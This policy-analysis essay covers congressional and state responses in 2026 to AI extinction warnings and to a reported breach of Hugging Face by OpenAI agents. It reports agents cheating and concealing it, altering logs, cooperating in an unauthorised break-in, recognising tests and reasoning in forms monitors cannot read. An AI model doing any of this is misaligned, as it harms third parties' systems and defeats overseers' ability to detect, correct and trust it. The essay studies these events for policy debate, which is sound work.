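On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity to say this. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

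In July, before Coxon's post, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international agreement, according to the think tank IFP. Their request was more practical than Coxon's post, and it did not prompt the same reaction in Congress.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's announcement. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Others brought up bills to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, or to require an off switch. Nathaniel Moran, who had asked Jack Clark about self-improving systems in 2025, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House had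 four working days left before the November elections.

One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," adding that, in their experience, people who make extreme predictions usually lose their credibility. The member supported a select committee, saying its members could learn about AI so that other committees' staff would not have to.

On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October and called it reckless that the company had continued testing after it detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).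 Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, noted that Hawley drew on that week's warnings of extinction to strengthen his inquiry into the breach.

Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the breach. He scheduled nobody from the AI companies.

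### Five witnesses on 30 September

Hawley chaired the public hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", held by a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He said Sam Altman had declined to attend. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The table lists the main danger each witness described and what he asked for.

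| Witness | Danger | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter, METR | Agents that cheat and then hide it | More public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Models that deceive people while pursuing other goals | Independent tests throughout development, closer monitoring, reasoning that people can read |
| Paul Ohm, Georgetown University | Hacking laws that depend on proving human intent | Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, where agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure |
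| Kurt Gaudette, Dragos, an industrial security firm | Attackers who use AI against utilities | Better sharing of information about threats, and a clear federal contact during attacks |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI systems that design their successors with little human supervision | More openness from companies, less computing power for automating research |

Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, gave the most complete argument that people could lose control of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed there was a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He said people would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, and would depend on those systems to explain what was happening.

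He gave three reasons why developers would find misalignment harder to notice. Models increasingly recognise tests, so good test results reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. They are also getting better at hacking, which includes altering the evidence. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn argument with recent examples. Kokotajlo said that the models in the breach had apparently had alignment training and reasonable scores on alignment tests.

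Kokotajlo asked for openness, because METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also wanted companies to move computing power away from automating research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for AI research and development, and he suggested about 10%, with the rest going to customers and safety work. He pointed out that Amodei, Altman and Musk all now agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and asked the government to make them do it. A fall in the trend towards automated research would show that they had.

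Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots". They answer part of the dispute between Clara Collier and Max Harms over whether engineers will get to learn from small failures, since engineers had now had a public one. Whether they will have many more depends on Kokotajlo's point about detection. When Gallego asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not interpret, Hobbhahn's answer was discouraging: "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than ordinary English, and had no reliable way to monitor it.

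### Loss of control, a cyberattack, or a faulty product

The hearing's title suggests both loss of control ("Rogue AI") and defence against enemies ("securing the homeland against attacks"). Three of the five witnesses spoke mainly about loss of control, meaning systems that act against their developers' wishes. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, likewise described the subject as agents "acting beyond human control".

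Gaudette spoke about misuse. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his account of an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered the attacker towards the network that ran the plant and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was not creating new kinds of attack on such systems but "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", much as Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018.

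OpenAI had favoured the security reading from the start. In July it called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". In August Dalton, speaking for the company, told Axios that criminals would soon deliberately deploy groups of agents in the same way. That prediction may well be true, but it moves attention from the company whose agents escaped to a future attacker.

The breach was a cyberattack on Hugging Face, whether a person or an AI carried it out. It was also a failure by OpenAI to control its own systems, though it lasted only until someone noticed. Stix and colleagues would probably class it as a deviation, because the damage was limited and OpenAI could still act once it knew. It would not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition of loss of control, but it easily meets the one in the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

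Hacking laws are hard to apply to an event of this kind because they generally depend on a person's intent, as Ohm explained, and no person intended this break-in. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology nevertheless sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing, asking the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

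Hawley proposed liability rules that addressed both misuse and loss of control. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. He told the hearing that AI agents were products, and that a company that made one recklessly should pay if it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. The legislation he had announced the day before would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, or to users who deploy an agent to commit a crime. The liability for reckless design would cover a case like OpenAI's, and the criminal penalties would cover a criminal who rents an agent.

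Liability applies after the damage is done, though, so it is a weak remedy for the catastrophe Kokotajlo described, which would leave nobody to sue. Hawley had already proposed in 2023 that Americans be able to sue AI firms, and the breach gave him a much better example than he had then.

### Would China stop?

Most Republicans on the subcommittee held views closer to President Donald Trump's than to their chairman's. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development and said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was also worried, and thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place".

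Gallego thought this picture of China made little sense, and asked why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents run loose in an economy and society it controls so closely. His argument is stronger for agents released to the public than for research inside a state-backed laboratory, where the temptation to get ahead is greatest. Kokotajlo and others had already addressed the problem in a policy roadmap, "AI 2040". As Lawfare describes it, the two countries would be very open about their AI research so that neither has to race out of fear of the other. The plan would work only if each side could check what the other was doing.

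The senators disagreed because they had different dangers in mind. Someone who fears what China would do with a powerful AI system has a reason to stay ahead. But if the main worry is that nobody can control such a system, staying ahead brings little safety, as Jill Tokuda had suggested in the House in 2025.

### What members feared in April

Some members of Congress had existential fears about AI before the breach. On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article reproduced by Rep. Dave Min's office. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether any panelist thought that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that sent Omaar's statement to Schumer's forum, answered, "I don't think it's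 going to kill us," though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

Other members raised pornographic deepfakes, federal workers who paste sensitive data into chatbots, energy use and the use of AI in the war with Iran. Many worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. That is a fear of misuse, and restricting access is the usual remedy. John McGuire of Virginia feared a machine that would refuse to obey soldiers because it judged a lethal order immoral. That could be loss of control in a literal sense, though few books about AI danger raise this concern.

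In early June, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on AI security. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* reports that the chair's opening remarks described AI agents as an "attack surface", meaning a set of points where an intruder could get in. The House Homeland Security Committee's summary, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), emphasised keeping the country ahead. Six weeks later, AI agents were the intruders in the Hugging Face breach.

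In April each member raised a different worry, and they had no common case to examine. By September the senators had dates, numbers of agents and a company to blame. They asked narrower questions, about who pays, who must report incidents and who may inspect the logs. The disagreement over China had barely changed.

### Trump, September and October

Within days of Coxon's post, Trump rejected the extinction warnings and put staying ahead of China first, as Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reported on 11 September. At the United Nations on 22 September, he said that American documents would call the technology "super intelligence" and promised to encourage it rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). That week António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the same assembly to adopt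 guardrails.

Trump then met President Xi Jinping in Washington. On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two leaders still agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 26 September, after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He likened the fear that everyone would die to global warming and the Russia investigation, which he has called hoaxes, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said he would rather not cooperate with China because America was far ahead.

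He made the same point on 29 September, saying that working with Xi on AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The same day he had lunch with AI executives, who signed a commitment to safety values and to "layers of controls and audits", which Trump called "morally binding". Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke to the press with him afterwards. In Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026), one of the first questions was who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime like hacking. Hawley's hearing took up that question the next morning. Andy Kim, its senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments would not be enough.

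Also on 29 September, Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 9 October he was calling anyone who used the old term the enemy. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, notes that the order binds only federal agencies. The episode shows that shared vocabulary can be poor evidence of influence. Trump's new name for AI is almost the title of Bostrom's book, but he means it as praise, and his using it does not show that Bostrom persuaded him.

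### The books against the breach and the insiders

The breach is the most likely cause of the September hearing. Hawley cited it in his letter to Altman, and his witnesses described it in detail. House Democrats had cited it in their August letter, a month before Coxon resigned, so the demand for hearings did not depend on his warning.

Coxon's post probably explains why events moved so quickly in September. OpenAI had admitted responsibility on 21 July, but Hawley did not open his investigation until two days after the post, and he cited the insiders' warnings when he opened it. Many of the most outspoken members had held their views for years. Ted Lieu had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Sanders had spoken about losing control in 2025. The resignation gave them an occasion to press their case, and for a week or two it made the subject hard for other members to avoid.

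There is much less evidence that the year's books influenced lawmakers. Neither the letters nor the press accounts of the hearing mention any of them. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act on frontier models, calls *Obsolete* "a masterpiece" on Lovely's website, but the state legislature had already passed his bill in 2025. The breach seems instead to have given Lovely a way to reach readers who had never heard of his book, through an article he wrote about it for TIME on 4 August.

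Some authors spoke to senators in person. Kokotajlo testified, and Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, spoke at Sanders's briefing. It is hard to tell how much their writing, rather than their other credentials, led to the invitations. Kokotajlo introduced himself to the subcommittee as a forecaster who had resigned from OpenAI. He did not mention *AI 2027* in his spoken statement, though the scenario had made him well known and JD Vance had read it. Tegmark's institute had organised the pause letter, which would have been reason enough to invite him.

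Books may still have shaped how people understood the breach. Long before any model altered a log, Bostrom's readers knew the idea that a machine might behave well in a test and deceive its makers elsewhere, and Kokotajlo could explain it in a sentence or two. But the senators could have learned it just as easily from METR's findings, Hobbhahn's research on deceptive models, or Anthropic's staff.

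## Which of the two dangers reached laws and official plans

Lawmakers had been writing both dangers into official texts for three years by the time senators questioned witnesses about the Hugging Face breach. The table compares the operative words of twelve laws, bills, orders and declarations, in date order. Operative words are those that create a duty or define what triggers it, so preambles and speeches are excluded.

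| Text | Which danger | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Both | Developers of the largest models report safety tests to the government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Both | Countries cooperate on research and policy | Not binding |
| SB 1047, California, August 2024 | Both | Developers write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut models down | The governor vetoed it |
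| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Both | Signatories assess and reduce four named risks | In effect; a voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| SB 53, California, September 2025 | Both | Large developers publish safety frameworks, follow them and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal), September 2025 | Both | Developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing | Bill |
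| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | Both | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order on advanced AI, June 2026 | Misuse, mainly hacking | Developers may show models to the government before release | In effect; voluntary for developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran), July 2026 | Loss of control | Developers keep the ability to slow or stop models and obey emergency orders | Bill |
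| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar), September 2026 | Loss of control | Nobody may build superintelligence, and advanced development pauses | Proposal |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Neither | Officials coordinate federal policy to keep America ahead | In operation |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Not separated | Signatories promise outside testing and shared alerts | Not binding |

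Seven of the twelve texts cover both dangers, two cover only loss of control, one covers only misuse, and one covers neither. The remaining text, the Paris Call, fits none of these groups because its main promises would help against either danger. In total, loss of control appears in nine texts and misuse in eight. Only SB 53 and the EU code are currently tied to legal duties on developers, and each covers both dangers.

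### How the wording developed

Joe Biden's executive order applied to large models that could seriously threaten security, and gave three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also enable powerful cyberattacks or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Two days later, the countries at Bletchley Park warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They promised to cooperate but set no rules.

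SB 1047 would have gone further. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and harms such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It also covered equally serious harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime. Developers would have had to be able to shut down the models they controlled.

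The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored SB 1047, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly supported it. This is stronger evidence of influence than any shared phrase, but it shows that authors and scientists campaigned for the bill, not that legislators acted on a book. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use.

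A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept both dangers but dropped the shutdown requirement. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm could come from a model that gives expert help with a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or ends up "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". In 2026 Newsom signed two more AI safety laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), they provide for independent bodies to assess new models by 2028 and a register of AI auditors by 2029, but not for an off switch. California therefore requires large developers to plan for loss of control and report it, but not to be able to stop it.

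Even the reporting duty is narrow, since SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI could have been required to report it only under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives that July, does not require death or injury. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control of such model" and theft of a model's weights.

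New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after the legislature agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. Under the New York law, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The EU code names four risks. Three are mainly about misuse: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fourth is loss of control, and the code lists self-improvement, resistance to goal changes and power-seeking among its possible sources. These sources closely match the intermediate goals Bostrom described in 2014. The ideas probably got into the code through experts. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group that drafted its technical safeguards, and the concepts had been common in alignment research for years.

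### The federal bills

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which cover loss of control, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties and competition. This list fits well with the concerns the two senators raised in their hearings, where Hawley worried about corporate power and Blumenthal about both misuse and loss of control.

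Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill is narrower. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the model down. They would also have 15 days to report incidents such as unintended conduct that kills ten people, sabotage of a shutdown order, or hiding an ability from monitors. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

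*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI breach and to Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. But the drafting stamp on the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The breach therefore almost certainly did not prompt the draft, though it gave the sponsors a vivid example by the time they introduced the bill. The press release lists support from several campaign groups, including Mark Beall's AI Policy Network, and mentions no book.

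Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a much stronger proposal on 3 September. Advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide. Anyone who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "superintelligence" covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and a court might find that some models already meet it.

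The worldwide ban resembles the remedy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Tegmark's institute had also gathered signatures for a prohibition in October 2025. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites neither the book nor the signature campaign. It supports the ban with recent incidents, messages between OpenAI's agents, and AI companies' promises to stop if their systems became unsafe. It also warns that AI could help create biological weapons, but the proposal's main rules concern what a system can do, regardless of who uses it.

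On the day Sanders and Casar announced their proposal, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

### What survived the change of president

After revoking Biden's order, Trump's administration at first saw AI mainly as a race with China that called for a hands-off policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The administration became more cautious after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 made officials worry about hacking.

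Trump's order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme in which companies can show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The headline's comparison with Biden's policy is loose, because Biden required developers to report their own test results. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) instead compares the scheme with the voluntary testing commitments that Biden's White House obtained from companies in 2023.

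The June order targets the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). These accounts of the order include no equivalent of Biden's clause about evading human control. The public cannot tell whether the reviewers look for such behaviour anyway. LaCasse reports that by September the White House had shared only an outline of the scheme with a handful of companies, and that a non-profit group had sued to obtain the details.

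Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he said it would coordinate federal work to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It would also protect Americans' interests, but that phrase is too general to commit it to working on either danger. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes a team of four led by Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

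Five days earlier, Trump had given his science adviser 60 days to write a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sanders and Casar want to make it a crime to build superintelligence.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would alert one another to serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, according to "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026).

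### How often federal documents mention each danger

The twelve texts mostly concern the most powerful models, so they contain little information about AI policy in general. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents whose latest major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They include laws, proposals, executive orders and agency papers that deal directly with AI.

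The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document on 24 kinds of risk from a list compiled at MIT. A score of 1 meant the document did not mention the risk, 2 meant the document mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 meant it described clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The table gives the results for the risks closest to misuse and loss of control.

| Kind of risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that score 3 |
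|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9% | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |

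At least 160 documents mention fraud, disinformation or cyberattacks, the three kinds of malicious use on the list. That is more than four times the 38 that mention AI pursuing its own goals. The counts for the three kinds can't be added together, because one document can mention all of them. The loss of human agency is partly about people handing decisions to machines, which is a gradual form of loss of control. Even if no document mentioned both that and AI pursuing its own goals, the two would total only 102 documents. Dangerous capabilities could count toward either danger, since either a criminal or a misaligned system could use them.

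Only nine documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting. Six months after the study period ended, OpenAI's agents cooperated to break into Hugging Face.

### What a coverage score misses

A score measures how much a document discusses a risk, so a high score does not mean that the government controls the risk, as Hung and colleagues note. Their collection also leaves out most laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Fraud, hacking and murder were crimes long before ChatGPT, so the figures probably understate how far the law already covers misuse. Much less old law deals with machines that act against their makers.

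Every document in the collection counts equally, whether or not it became law. Part of an act about flood forecasting, which mentions AI as a possible subject for research fellows, has the same weight as a major executive order. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines loss of control in seven parts, but it counts as one mention.

The scoring also has problems. The project chose Claude after comparing models with expert reviewers on only six documents. In the study's appendix, the descriptions of fraud and cyberattacks are swapped. The counts match those in the main text, and even if the two categories were mixed up throughout, both would still have far higher counts than AI pursuing its own goals.

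### State committees and the research literature

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They recorded which of the 24 risks on the MIT list each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the research papers behind the list.

None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, while 48% of the papers did. Cyberattacks and weapons appeared in 16% of the reports and 57% of the papers. The study's text gives 13% for the reports, but the 16% in its table is more plausible because no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%. Other kinds of misuse were about as common in the reports as in the papers. Disinformation and surveillance appeared in 50% of the reports and 51% of the papers, and fraud appeared in 44% of the reports and 40% of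 the papers.

Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the researchers, because the MIT list draws on papers that set out to classify AI risks. The committees had other purposes, including economic growth (eleven committees) and better government services (ten), so they mostly discussed AI that a state might buy or encourage. Half the reports said AI might work less well for some groups of people, compared with 17% of the papers.

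The reports are also a poor guide to the laws states later passed. California's 2023 report, like the others in the study, does not mention AI pursuing its own goals, but in 2025 the state passed SB 53, which covers loss of control. New York, the other state in the table of twelve texts with a law on loss of control, is not among the 18 studied.

### Work as a third priority

Many legislators were more concerned with jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation, and a language model classified 5,317 of them, or 27%, as relevant to work. That share rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in the first four months of 2026. The model's labels matched a human coder's on 98% of a sample of 538.

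Of the responses these speakers proposed, 55.2% involved promoting or investing in AI, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, 20.6% training, and 2.3% compensating people who lose out. Radical-left parties most often described AI as a threat to workers, while conservative and radical-right parties mostly described it as an opportunity.

The study did not count speeches about misuse or loss of control, so it cannot show that work mattered more than either. Its keyword search was also deliberately broad, so a speech about factory robots could be counted. But legislators who spoke about AI were clearly concerned with much more than misuse and loss of control. Even in 2026, speeches about AI and related technologies made up only 1.7% of all speeches.

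### Why misuse may be easier to legislate

Agencies can often act against misuse without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu's office called this an awkward use of export law, but it worked. The government had no clear power to order a company to shut down a system that had escaped its control, and Lieu and Moran want to create that power.

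Legislators have still proposed agencies, even though none is an obvious choice. Lieu and Moran chose the Department of Homeland Security, and Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which already runs nuclear weapons laboratories. Only the Sanders–Casar proposal needs a new agency. The federal mapping fits this explanation better than the twelve texts do. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks attract more attention and detail when they match an established kind of regulation, such as privacy or computer security.

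Misuse also has an offender whom legislators can name. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, defines a foreign terrorist organisation, according to the copy on congress.wiki. Loss of control may have no such offender, which is why California's drafters compared machines with people. But most of the twelve texts put duties on developers, who can be named in either case. They do not add penalties for terrorists or hackers, whose acts are already illegal. Having an offender to name helps explain why so much older law covers misuse, but it does not explain the wording of the new laws.

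Misuse has a clearer advantage in measurement. Under SB 53, harm does not count as a catastrophic risk if it comes from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and the FRONTIER Act has the same exception. This makes uplift, the help a model adds beyond what is already public, a legal test. Uplift is still hard to measure, as RAND's trials and the companies' later caution show, but officials at least know what to compare.

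Drafters have no equivalent for loss of control, so they define it by deaths and damage or by a list of worrying behaviours. A definition that requires deaths may miss early incidents like the Hugging Face breach, while one that lists every departure from instructions may include ordinary malfunctions. Stix and colleagues warn that without a usable definition, officials may raise false alarms or miss real warnings.

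Companies' own safety policies tend to address misuse more fully than loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, and the scores ran from 8% to 34%. The policies tended to concentrate on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Their measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", often little more than descriptions of future research. This weakens SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, because a company that has promised only to study loss of control has made very few commitments it could break.

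Officials outside America face the same problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, ranks misuse and crime among the most pressing risks. It places loss of control among catastrophic risks whose triggers nobody understands well enough, but still recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release and keeping the option of shutting systems down.

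A dramatic event can push legislators to act before anyone has solved the problem of measurement. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the talks told the news site Semafor that Jacob Coxon's resignation was the main reason for them. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress that week for mandatory national safety rules.

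## Whether the two framings became rival camps

Most laws and bills on advanced AI cover both misuse and loss of control, so people who fear one have evidently been able to work with people who fear the other. AI experts have quarrelled in public for years, mostly about other questions, though journalists often write as if there were two sides.

People can disagree without forming camps. Four signs would show that a disagreement had gone that far:

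- People on each side work mainly with one another.
- Each side has its own sources of money.
- The sides take opposite positions on the same bill because of the disagreement.
- They openly attack each other's motives.

Writers often confuse three divisions: misuse against loss of control, present harms against future catastrophe, and slowing AI against speeding it up.

### Misuse against loss of control

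Many of the same people warn of both misuse and loss of control. Bengio and Russell testified to US senators about both in 2023, and Amodei's 2026 essay covers both. The 2018 report on malicious use had co-authors from Bostrom's institute. Researchers also tend to treat the two as parts of one field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that AI safety research covers misuse of freely available models as well as agents that improve themselves or collude.

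The money overlaps too. Open Philanthropy has funded safety research as well as RAND, which studied AI-assisted biological attacks.

The fight over California's SB 1047 is the best test of how people vote and lobby, because the bill covered both misuse and loss of control. Musk joined Hinton, Bengio and Russell in supporting it and said California should probably pass it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House.

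Among the bill's opponents, OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought that holding developers responsible for what others did with their models would discourage them from sharing models with universities and small companies. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

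None of them proposed keeping the rules on misuse and dropping those on loss of control, or the reverse. Lofgren's objection was about present harms, and OpenAI's and Li's were mainly about damage to innovation. The two framings therefore did not produce opposite positions on this bill, the case where such a split was most likely to appear.

### Gradualists and people who want a halt

People who fear loss of control disagree sharply about how it would happen. Gradualists expect AI to change the world visibly before any system could overpower humanity, which would give people time to learn from failures. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, made this view measurable in 2018 by predicting that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thinks daily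 life could look fairly normal until a system suddenly becomes capable enough to overpower humanity.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the point at length in 2021 and chose to bet on whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky a little, but both had thought it unlikely. Fast progress in mathematics also does not show whether the first system able to overpower people will resemble the ones before it.

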